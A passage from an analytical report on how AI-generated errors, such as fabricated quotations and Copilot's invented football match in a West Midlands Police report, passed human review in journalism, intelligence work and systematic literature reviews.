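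Wired had published an excerpt from the book, and its reporter later questioned Rosenbaum about his methods for *We Asked the Future of Truth Author to Explain* (Knibbs, 2026). The magazine withdrew the excerpt because it could not establish how much of the text AI had written. Rosenbaum maintains that he wrote the book himself. (In his October essay, he asks ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and prints the answer as a quotation. A chatbot's answer is not evidence of its maker's position.)

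### A summary in quotation marks

The New York Times had made a similar mistake itself a month earlier. On 14 April 2026, it published an article by its Canada bureau chief about members of parliament who had switched parties. The article quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling them "turncoats" in a March speech. According to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the quotation appeared in print on page A7 and stayed online until 1 May.

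The editors then added a note, which Willison (2026) reproduces. They explained that the supposed remark was a "summary of his views about Canadian politics that A.I. rendered as a quotation", and said the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

Press Gazette's *AI in journalism* (2026), a British trade publication's running list of AI mistakes in the news media, includes both the false and genuine quotations. In the false one, Poilievre says that if the defectors have "any shred of integrity left", they should resign that night and stand in a by-election. In the genuine one, from a speech in April, he says that constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out". Both are hostile to defectors and sound like an opposition leader, so an editor would hardly notice anything odd. But in the first he demands that individual politicians resign, while in the second he proposes giving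 voters a new power. The summary may reflect things Poilievre said on other occasions, but it misreported both the content and the wording of the speech.

The error began during extraction, when the tool put its own summary in quotation marks. The reporter accepted it, and whatever editing the article received before printing did not catch it. In their note, the editors blame only the reporter.

A reader seems to have found the error first. The day after publication, she asked the bureau chief on Bluesky where the quotation came from, because she could not find it in Poilievre's March speeches. The paper corrected the article 16 days later. It also sent its freelancers a reminder of its rules on generative AI, which Pugliese, in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, interprets as an effort to prevent further use of AI in writing. But the paper's own bureau chief wrote the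 Poilievre article, and the error came from research rather than writing.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, had a comparable failure in February. It published an article on a Friday with AI-generated quotations attributed to a source who had not said them, and retracted it by Sunday. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) says the site had covered the risks of relying on AI for years and had a written policy that reflected them. A review of its recent work found no further cases.

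Rosenbaum was writing a book about AI and truth, and Ars Technica had reported on this risk, so both had a general warning. Their experience fits the finding by Blanchard and colleagues that general warnings only weakly affect how much people rely on wrong answers.

### Assistants answering news questions

These cases came to light one at a time, so a systematic test gives a better idea of how often AI tools produce such errors before anyone edits them. The largest such test on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published in October 2025. It appears to be the latest edition, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited its results in July 2026.

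In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" With each question, the broadcasters asked the assistants to use their own reporting where possible. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

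At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had a problem of some kind. The rate of significant problems was 76% for Gemini, 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Gemini's rate was high mainly because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems.

| Kind of significant problem | Share of answers | Approximate number of answers |
|---|---|---|
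| Sourcing, such as a cited page that does not support the claim | 31% of 2,709 | 840 |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% of 2,709 | 540 |
| Insufficient context | 14% of 2,709 | 380 |
| Inaccurate direct quotations | 12% of the 1,053 answers that had any | 125 |

Some of the false quotations arose in much the same way as Poilievre's. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". He had said "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he called the trade war stupid, and the evaluator at Radio-Canada thought ChatGPT had probably turned their paraphrase into a quotation.

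Other quotations changed for no apparent reason. The BBC had quoted a union leader saying her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity's answer, under the heading "Key Quotes", gave this as "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The meaning is nearly the same and the grammar is correct, so a reader could spot the change only by comparing the answer with the BBC article. The answer also contained two quotations that the evaluators could not find anywhere.

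The BBC also compared its own results with those of a test it had run about six months earlier. The share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%. This is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of some assistants, and one round had only 362 answers and the other 237.

The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome. Their journalists were judging how AI companies treated their employers' work, and EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) shows that the EBU was pressing regulators to act. Asking assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may also have caused some of the sourcing problems, if an assistant credited that broadcaster with material from elsewhere. In any case, the 45% should not be applied to current assistants, because ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o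 and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both long since replaced.

A newer test had better results on a narrower task. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, gave six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*), and every chatbot caught the false premise. An assistant that rejects a well-known falsehood may still alter a quotation, so the result doesn't show that the problems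 in the EBU and BBC test have gone away.

### Tests of research tools

An editor who doubts a quotation may ask an AI tool where it comes from. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested nearly the same task for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

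The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. In 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers, citations led to error pages. Tools also linked to copies of an article on other sites instead of the original, which makes it harder to recognise that the copies come from one source.

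The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results, so the comparison favored Google. They also ran each query only once, and all the tools have changed a great deal since. The test still supports searching for the exact words of a quotation and opening the page that contains them, instead of accepting an assistant's statement about where they appeared. Such a statement can introduce errors like the attribution of Broussard's genuine words to the wrong title.

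Columbia Journalism Review published a second set of tests that August, *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), which is more informative about omissions. Hilke Schellmann, a reporter and journalism professor, and her team had four chatbots summarise local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York. They ran each of six prompts five times and compared the results with summaries that people had written.

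The chatbots' short summaries, of about 200 words, were good, and all but Gemini 2.5 Pro's beat the human ones, with more facts and almost no invented content. But their long summaries, of about 500 words, contained only about half the facts in the human versions. ChatGPT-4o was the most reliable of the four, with fewer than 1% of its facts wrong or invented. Someone checking its long summary line by line against the transcript would therefore have found almost nothing to correct, even though it left out many facts that a person had thought worth including.

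The human summaries are an imperfect standard, since two careful people would also choose somewhat different facts. But each took three to four hours to write, compared with about a minute for the chatbots, and much of that time presumably went into deciding what mattered.

Schellmann's team also tested five tools for finding scientific papers: Elicit, Semantic Scholar, ResearchRabbit, Inciteful and Consensus. They gave each tool four award-winning papers, whose literature reviews cited between 31 and 79 works, and asked for related research. Most tools found less than 6% of the cited works, and often none. Semantic Scholar had the best single result, at about 50%.

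These figures underestimate search recall, because a tool may find relevant work that the original scientists did not cite. But the tools' results also differed from one another, and most tools gave different results when the team repeated a search a few days later, so they can't all have been finding the same better list. Schellmann warns that a journalist relying on such results could miss published criticism of a study and report it as a breakthrough. Nothing in the article would look wrong, and the critics might never see it.

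### Why most known cases involve quotations

In the EBU and BBC test, journalists examined every answer and found that about three times as many had a significant problem with context as with quotations. But in the exposed cases in journalism and publishing, Rosenbaum, The New York Times and Ars Technica were all held to account for quotations rather than omissions.

The difference probably has more to do with how people discover errors than with how often they occur. Let $S_q$ and $S_o$ be the numbers of false quotations and omissions that reach publication, and $r_q$ and $r_o$ the chances that somebody publicly exposes one of each. The ratio of known cases is then

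$$\frac{K_q}{K_o}=\frac{S_q}{S_o}\times\frac{r_q}{r_o}$$

Suppose omissions are three times as common as false quotations, as the test suggests, and that 30% of false quotations are exposed but only 1% of omissions. (Both percentages are invented.) The known cases would then include ten false quotations for every omission. The threefold figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from unedited chatbot answers and counts answers rather than separate errors. Editing may well remove some kinds of error more than others.

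There are good reasons to expect a large gap in exposure. A false quotation names a person who knows what she said and often has a reputation to protect. A reporter can get a denial by asking her, as the Times did with Swisher and Barrett. The standard is also clear, because she either said the words or didn't. If the quotation is attributed to a public speech, any patient reader can look for it.

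Hardly anyone is well placed to get an omission corrected. A scientist whose study an article ignores has to come across the article, realise that the study was relevant and persuade the editor that leaving it out was a mistake. Editors leave things out of every article, so they can nearly always defend the omission as a choice. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the EBU and BBC published with their study, lists the omission of important details and viewpoints as failures in their own right. But the evaluators who found these omissions were journalists whose job was to look for what was missing, and few readers of an ordinary article will do that.

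The record is also uneven because journalists are more likely to examine a heavily promoted book or a national newspaper than a trade newsletter. An error counts as an AI error only if someone establishes that AI was involved, usually because the writer or outlet admits it. Much of Press Gazette's list covers scandals about fake authors and writers who broke their employer's rules on AI, so it can't serve as a sample of errors. A team that used such lists to decide what to check would spend its time on quotations and very little on looking for missing evidence.

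An invented statement is much harder to expose when it is paraphrased than when it is quoted. McIntyre said of the words the book wrongly attributed to him, "One might say that about my work, without the quotation marks". He was the person best placed to object, and he would have accepted the sentence as a paraphrase, although it apparently came from a machine. Poilievre's case is more worrying because the AI summary differed in substance from the speech that the Times later quoted. If the article had paraphrased the summary, the reader on Bluesky would have had no exact words to look for, and the demand for immediate resignations might still be online.

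## Errors that passed review in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts paraphrase nearly all their evidence, and much of it is secret, so the people who could recognise a false statement seldom see the report. American agencies try to compensate with rules on how analysts describe their sources and their doubts. Those rules are a useful standard for judging a report that West Midlands Police wrote in October 2025, which mentioned a football match that never took place, although they don't apply to British police forces.

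### From reports to judgements

An assessment starts from reports, such as an informant's account, an intercepted call, a satellite image or a news article. The analyst describes how good each source is, draws a judgement from all of them and states how sure she is of it. Two 2015 directives from the US Director of National Intelligence govern these steps.

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206 requires analysts to cite the reporting behind their judgements and to describe whatever affects its credibility, such as how the source got the information, any bias the source may have and how old the information is. Analysts can then use a source summary statement to explain how strong the evidence is as a whole and which sources matter most.

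ICD 203 covers the analysis. Analysts have to separate information from their own assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations and explain their uncertainty. The directive also gives words of probability fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
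| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is different from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Someone who has tossed a fair coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers easily mistake "high confidence that an attack is likely" for near certainty.

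An analyst writing about free buses in the invented town of Ellersby might judge it likely that free fares raised ridership. She would state separately that her confidence is low, because the only evidence is a six-month trial during which the town also ran extra buses. She could follow both directives and still misread the evaluation, but a reviewer would know which document to check.

The same rules would make it awkward to rely on a chatbot. An honest source description would be something like "answer from an AI search tool; nobody opened the underlying page", and few reviewers would accept a key judgement based on such a source.

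### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, played Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel with no visiting fans in the stadium. According to the home secretary's statement in Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Birmingham City Council decided to exclude them on the advice of its safety advisory group, which acted on a recommendation by West Midlands Police.

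In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke gave the home secretary his preliminary views on the police's evidence. Cooke was then chief inspector of constabulary, the official who inspects police forces, and his team had received about 200 documents and held 20 interviews. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee reported on its inquiry in February, in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

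Both accepted that the match was high-risk. The police had intelligence of tension in Birmingham, including calls for local people to "arm themselves". The force first planned for visiting fans to attend, and changed its mind mainly because of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | A West Midlands officer speaks to Dutch police commanders by video. Nobody records the meeting. |
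| 7 October | The police brief the advisory group orally, with one factual slip, about burning flags. |
| 10 October | The force's gold commander, who sets the overall strategy, sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate statements about Amsterdam. Some of its information came from an AI search. |
| 16 October | The police brief the group again without repeating the inaccuracies. The group advises that no visiting fans should get tickets. |
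| 24 October | The group reconsiders the matter, using a longer written report by the police that names the nonexistent match. |
| 1 December and 6 January 2026 | The chief constable, Craig Guildford, tells the Home Affairs Committee that the match did not come from AI. |
| 12 January | Guildford writes to the committee that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. |

(The committee's references date the written report 23 October, the day before the meeting.)

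The advisory group had therefore given its advice eight days before it received the report with the invented match, so the match did not cause the ban. It could still have affected the decision to keep the ban, because the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". This may be the decision that the Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC (2026), means when it says the report "underpinned" the decision, since the report arrived too late to influence the original advice.

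Other AI material arrived earlier, in the letter of 10 October. Cooke also points out that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they decided what to recommend, even though their colleagues did not repeat them aloud on 16 October. AI errors may therefore have contributed to the ban, but neither inquiry shows that the commanders would have recommended something else without them.

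### Copilot's errors and the officers' own

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report:

| Statement in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch commanders gave the number as 1,200 |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force merged several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
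| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
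| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The West Ham match is the only item on this list that Cooke traced to AI. Someone from the force told his inspectors that it came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". A month later, the Home Affairs Committee reported confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The committee doesn't specify which claims, but as evidence that senior officers repeated them, it cites the same exchange with Guildford in which members asked about the 500 to 600 fans, the links to the army and the people in the river. Those three claims are therefore probably the best candidates for having come from Copilot.

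The figure of 5,000 officers seems to have come from a person. Guildford told the committee it was a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but for a match that Israel's national team played in Paris. Somebody may have applied the Paris figure to the wrong match, much as the models that Hirsch and colleagues tested attached facts to the wrong page when they combined several pages.

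The police records of the meeting contain yet another number, about 2,000, and nobody can now establish what the Dutch commanders said. The meeting was in English, and the participants' accounts of it differ. The West Midlands officer told the inspectors that he took notes by hand, wrote them up in an email and then disposed of the notes. If he had kept them, the inspectors might have been able to tell whether a claim came from the Dutch police, a misunderstanding or a later search.

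The Dutch police do confirm one remark that strongly influenced the force, that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. They told the committee that they meant the confrontation between the fans and local people, not only the fans' behaviour, but the force used the remark as evidence about one side.

The force had assessed the official Dutch reports, which recorded that the person in the canal was a Maccabi fan. Anyone checking the force's report could have found the reversal by comparing its sentence about the canal with the Dutch reports, whether a person or Copilot had introduced the error.

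### How the report got past its reviewers

West Midlands Police had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating this kind of material. Cooke found that some of the report's contents had never passed through it, and that the officer responsible for intelligence on the match had not helped prepare the report. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody told Guildford about it at first.

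The report apparently had approval from the most senior level of the force. Such approval adds little if the approver sees only the finished text.

The advisory group could also have caught the errors. On 9 October, its chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the fans. The police replied with the letter of 10 October, which included the AI-sourced material. Before the meeting on 24 October, the chair asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The police then delivered a longer report with more errors. The committee concluded that the group had challenged the police too little and had given them a chance to "further harden their evidence".

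The chair reasonably asked for a better case, but the police could meet those requests by writing more forcefully. A request for the page or document behind each claim would have been harder to meet, because the official Dutch reports contradicted several of the claims and the West Ham match had no genuine source.

Reviewers can miss an error even when they have a document that contradicts it. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told the committee on 1 December that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the police's account.

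Guildford gave two wrong explanations of the West Ham match before the right one. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping", and on 6 January to a Google search, adding that the force did not use AI. By then, people within the force had disclosed the use of Copilot, but not to him. He had relied on colleagues' advice about the error, as the report's readers had relied on the police. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it but criticised his "lack of professional curiosity".

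The *Sunday Times* raised public doubts about the report in November, after asking the Dutch police about it. A reporter found the errors by asking the people who would know, as happened with the invented quotations in Rosenbaum's book. Cooke cautions, however, that it was unsurprising that the Dutch police did not recognise everything in the report, because it combined several sources and only some of its material came from the meeting on 1 October. With citations of the kind that ICD 206 requires, the newspaper would have known which claims to put to the Dutch police.

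### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, believe and remember evidence that fits what one already thinks. Cooke concluded that it had affected the content of the police's assessments and how strongly the force presented them. The Home Affairs Committee agreed. Neither found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation.

The bias seems to have affected what evidence the force gathered as well as how it wrote the report, so contrary evidence had fewer ways to reach the report. The force consulted the Dutch police, but apparently not police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It consulted representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban, although it had heard from many people who opposed the match or the fans' presence.

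A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an analyst starts with even odds on a claim and that six independent reports are available. Three of them each make the claim three times as likely, in terms of odds, and three make it a third as likely. Together they cancel out:

$$1\times 3^3\times\left(\tfrac13\right)^3=1$$

The claim should stay at 50%. If she never looks for the contrary reports, or finds a reason to dismiss each one, the odds become 27 to 1 and the claim seems 96% certain, even if every report she cites is accurate.

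Apart from the West Ham match, all seven other inaccuracies on Cooke's list made the disorder in Amsterdam, or the threat from Maccabi's fans, look greater. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would have been $(1/2)^7$, or 0.8%. That figure overstates the evidence against chance, because four of the seven come from a single passage about the same group of fans, and the inspectors were examining complaints of exaggeration. Still, an editor can easily sort her corrections by direction. If the errors all went the same way, random carelessness alone probably doesn't explain them.

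One slanted source or one slanted AI answer could also explain the pattern, without any bias on the writer's part. In the DeepTRACE audit, research agents often gave the side of a debate that the question's wording favoured. An officer who asked Copilot what disorder Maccabi fans had caused might well have received a one-sided answer. The evidence about the actual query is confidential, so this is only a possibility.

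Confirmation bias also helps AI errors pass review. Some respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues said they check an AI's answer if it contradicts what they know. They have no such reason to check a false claim that fits their expectations. By October, the West Midlands commanders expected to read that Maccabi's fans were dangerous.

### Layering

Uncertainty can also disappear gradually, as one assessment builds on another. In its July 2004 report on the prewar assessments of Iraq's weapons, the US Senate's intelligence committee found that analysts had, in several important cases, based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying forward their uncertainty. The committee called this "layering".

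The assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons shows how the layers can form. According to the presidential commission that reported on the same failures in 2005, analysts relied heavily on satellite images of one type of tanker truck. They took the trucks as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and then took the movements as a sign that it had resumed its weapons programme. After the invasion, investigators found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production.

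Suppose that a conclusion needs three judgements, $A$, $B$ and $C$, to be true. The probability that all of them are true is

$$P(A,B,C)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B)$$

where $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ if $A$ is true. If the judgements are independent and each has a probability of 80%, the result is

$$0.8\times0.8\times0.8=0.512$$

or about 51%. In the terms of ICD 203, three judgements on the border between "likely" and "very likely" yield a "roughly even chance". An analyst who treats $A$ and $B$ as settled will report 80% instead. Nobody in the chain needs to have misjudged anything for this to happen, because each 80% may be exactly right.

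Combined uncertainty is even harder to see when probabilities are given in words rather than numbers. "Likely" covers 55 to 80%, so if a conclusion depends on three independent judgements that are each "likely", the probability that all three are true is between 17 and 51%. For the conclusion to reach 80%, each judgement would need a probability of about 93%.

Multiplying three 80% probabilities to get 51% assumes that the judgements are independent. If they tend to be true or false together, the combined probability can be as high as 80%, and if they tend to be false in different cases, it can fall to 40%. The conclusion may also be true for some other reason. If it had a 20% chance of being true even when at least one judgement is false, its overall probability would be $0.512+0.488\times0.2$, or about 61%. Multiplication also applies only if the conclusion needs every judgement. If each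 judgement independently supports the conclusion on its own, having three makes the conclusion stronger.

One claim from Birmingham lost its qualifiers when the police repeated it in public. The written report of October stated that "approximately" 500 to 600 fans had been "apparently intentionally targeting Muslim communities". On 21 November, the police told the Home Affairs Committee that "between 500 and 600 Maccabi fans deliberately targeted Muslim communities". The committee mentions no new evidence that would have justified dropping "approximately" and "apparently", and the Dutch police have since denied that the disorder took place in Muslim neighbourhoods.

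Later statements also drew on the report. An officer told the inspectors that the force had taken its key media messages from it. In a recorded briefing, the commander who had written the report told officers policing the match that the decisions were "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans". The advisory group had also considered wider risks, including protests, so by this stage the account left out part of the reasoning as well as the uncertainty.

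AI agents could make layering faster. An agent that retrieves an old assessment, a press statement and a news story can treat all three as evidence, even though the second and third may only repeat the first (the false corroboration described earlier). If the agent then drops the word "apparently" from its notes, the person editing the final draft may add a cautious word to the conclusion, but she cannot know how many doubts have been dropped from the evidence behind it.

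### How agencies use AI and what review they require

As an earlier section described, the CIA has used AI to generate an intelligence report, and its analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite this material. ICD 203 and ICD 206 set requirements for the finished product, so it seems reasonable to hold an AI-written draft to them. A model could probably check quite well whether each judgement has a term of likelihood and each source has a description, but this wouldn't show whether the descriptions are true. For example, a draft could pass a format check while describing the source for the West Ham match as "a reliable record of European fixtures".

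If an analyst cites an AI tool as her source for a sentence, the reviewer knows where the sentence came from but still has no evidence for it. Analysts should open any page the tool finds before citing it.

In Birmingham, acting chief constable Scott Green's immediate response was to suspend Copilot throughout the force to avoid hallucinations, The JC reported. According to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026), the suspension was still in force in early March. Suspending Copilot would have kept the West Ham match out of the report, but not the figure of 5,000 officers, and it would not have involved the intelligence unit in preparing the report.

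The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026, under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate recommended that the College of Policing update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI, and that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI. It also recommended that new guidance for safety advisory groups, due by the end of the year, tell members to declare where they have used AI and to treat AI-generated material as always needing human verification.

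Declaring the use of AI would have helped here because the advisory group and the chief constable did not know that Copilot had supplied part of the evidence. The requirement for human verification is weaker than it sounds unless it specifies what people have to compare. Several people handled the October report before the advisory group relied on it, and any of them could have said in good faith that a human had reviewed it.

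The police conduct investigation may eventually show more about who knew what. In August 2026, the IOPC announced that it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer. It alleges that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The allegations against Guildford and the senior officer who led the compiling of the report are that they failed to ensure the report was accurate, whatever the source of its information.

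## Errors in literature reviews and policy reports

Systematic reviewers have to keep much better records than the police did in Birmingham. They write a protocol in advance and list the studies they found, rejected and used, so researchers can measure how often people and AI make mistakes at each step.

*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes the traditional procedure for systematic reviews, which often takes more than a year. *PARIS* (2026), a paper about a system that automates the whole process, describes what AI can do at most stages.

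| Step | What the team does | What AI now does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Queries several databases and removes duplicate records | Drafts the queries and helps to match duplicates |
| Screening | Rejects irrelevant records by title and abstract, then reads the remaining papers in full | Ranks records or classifies them by the team's criteria |
| Data extraction | Copies results, sample sizes and other details into a table, and judges each study's risk of bias | Fills in the table and proposes ratings of bias |
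| Pooling | Combines the results into a weighted average | Mostly supplies the numbers, while statistical software does the arithmetic |
| Interpretation | Explains what the result means and to whom it applies | Drafts summaries and discussion text |

### Search and screening

Cochrane, an international network known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence, advises its authors to follow guidance that is cautious about AI searches. The guidance accepts research agents for getting an early sense of the literature but not for any formal search, because their results depend heavily on which databases they can reach. (A later section explains how to estimate what a search missed.)

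If a screening tool keeps an irrelevant record, somebody will probably reject it after reading the full paper, but if the tool rejects an eligible record, nobody may look at that record again. The most important measure is therefore sensitivity, the share of eligible studies that the tool keeps. Specificity is the share of ineligible studies it rejects.

Some of the best results for AI come from *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which tested a system called otto-SR. On 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. Graduate-level researchers had a similar specificity, 98.1%, but a sensitivity of only 81.7%, so they missed more than five times as many eligible studies.

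The researchers then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews with a total of 146,276 records. According to Cao, who presented the results in May 2026, this took two days and replaced about 12 years of human work. The system found 114 eligible studies, whereas the original authors had found 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. After two people checked the output, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

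If the 97.9% specificity held for all 146,276 records, otto-SR would let through about 3,070 irrelevant ones along with roughly 110 of the 114 eligible studies. That is still a lot of reading, but a person can read about 3,000 abstracts far more easily than 146,000.

Older models had already done well under easier conditions. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on material from 23 Cochrane reviews. The first test used 800 records, split evenly between eligible and ineligible studies. The best model kept every eligible study, while the best human result was 77.5% of them.

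In real searches, ineligible records far outnumber eligible ones. If 1% of the records are eligible, a tool that rejects everything is 99% accurate but useless. *PARIS* cites a preregistered test in which GPT-4 seemed to match human accuracy on some tasks, but not after the researchers corrected for chance agreement and for the imbalance between eligible and ineligible records. It also cites an evaluation of 18 models on three reviews, in which AI reduced one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%. The results depended strongly on how the team worded its criteria, so good performance in one review is weak evidence of how well AI will perform in another.

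### Data extraction

Human extraction is a less accurate benchmark than one might expect. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite evidence that about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most realistic comparison of data extraction with and without AI. In six reviews that were already under way, one group of people extracted the data in the usual way, while Claude (versions 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the same data and a person checked its work. Adjudicators then judged both sets of answers without knowing which method had produced them. The test covered 9,341 items from 63 studies, and using AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

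Several other studies tested AI on its own or had people work with its output. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot in which two medical researchers did half their extractions alone and half with suggestions from the LEADS model. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* tested Claude on ten randomised trials. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, reports the least encouraging results.

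| Study | Who extracted the data | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy of people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* | AI alone | 93.1% | 79.7% |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | AI, then a human verifier | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* | A person who could see the AI's answers | 85% | 80% |
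| *AI-driven evidence synthesis* | AI alone | 94.8% | – |
| *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* | AI alone | 72.9% | – |

In all three studies with a human comparison, the work done with AI was more accurate. Gartlehner and colleagues found only a small difference, using models that are now very old, and the LEADS pilot had two participants. Still, these studies give no evidence that a team loses accuracy by letting a model do the first extraction.

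Accuracy varies widely between kinds of data, which the averages don't show. Claude's accuracy was 94.8% overall but 78.0% for baseline characteristics, such as the details of the patients at the start of a trial. In the health economics review, 25.4% of the cost items were wrong, and no study had a fully correct extraction. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) covers a scoping review (a broad survey of what research exists) with complicated concepts. With the simpler of two prompts, the model was 83.3% accurate for citation details but only 9.6% accurate for key findings. An overall figure is therefore of little use for judging a tool unless one knows how many of the items were simple ones, such as titles and dates.

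Models can also rate the risk of bias in a study. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR's agreement with the reference ratings was 0.98 for randomised trials and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests.

### Do human checkers catch the errors?

Gartlehner and colleagues found that 9.0% of items were still incorrect after a person had verified Claude's work, and 2.5% had errors that the adjudicators classed as major. For people working without AI, the figures were 11.0% and 2.7%. Studies had 148 items on average, so a verified extraction still contained about 13 errors, nearly four of them major.

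Calculating the share of Claude's errors that the verifiers caught also requires the error rate before verification. If Claude had got 15% of the items wrong, the verifiers would have removed two-fifths of its errors. If it had got 10% wrong, they would have removed only a tenth. The LEADS pilot and *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, in which two participants each corrected AI extractions from five studies, have the same limitation. In both, people did better with AI than without it, but that result doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes they noticed.

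After verification, 99.2% of the values in the table were correct, but the table contained only 89.4% of the values it should have. Missing values were the most common error in both groups. A verifier who checks every value in the table against the paper will therefore find few errors. She would do better to search the paper for the values missing from the empty cells.

*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that models without a human verifier also rarely extracted anything false but often left out key information. Prompts written for the specific task improved recall by up to 15%.

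Having two people or systems extract the data independently exposes some omissions but also raises false alarms. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the two methods disagreed on 22.8% of the items. The methods' error rates add up to only 20.0%, so both answers must have been acceptable in some of those cases.

### How one wrong number changes a pooled result

Errors in extraction matter most when they enter a meta-analysis, the calculation that pools the results of several studies. In the simplest version, each trial's effect $y_i$ gets a weight $w_i$ based on its standard error, which measures how uncertain the effect is:

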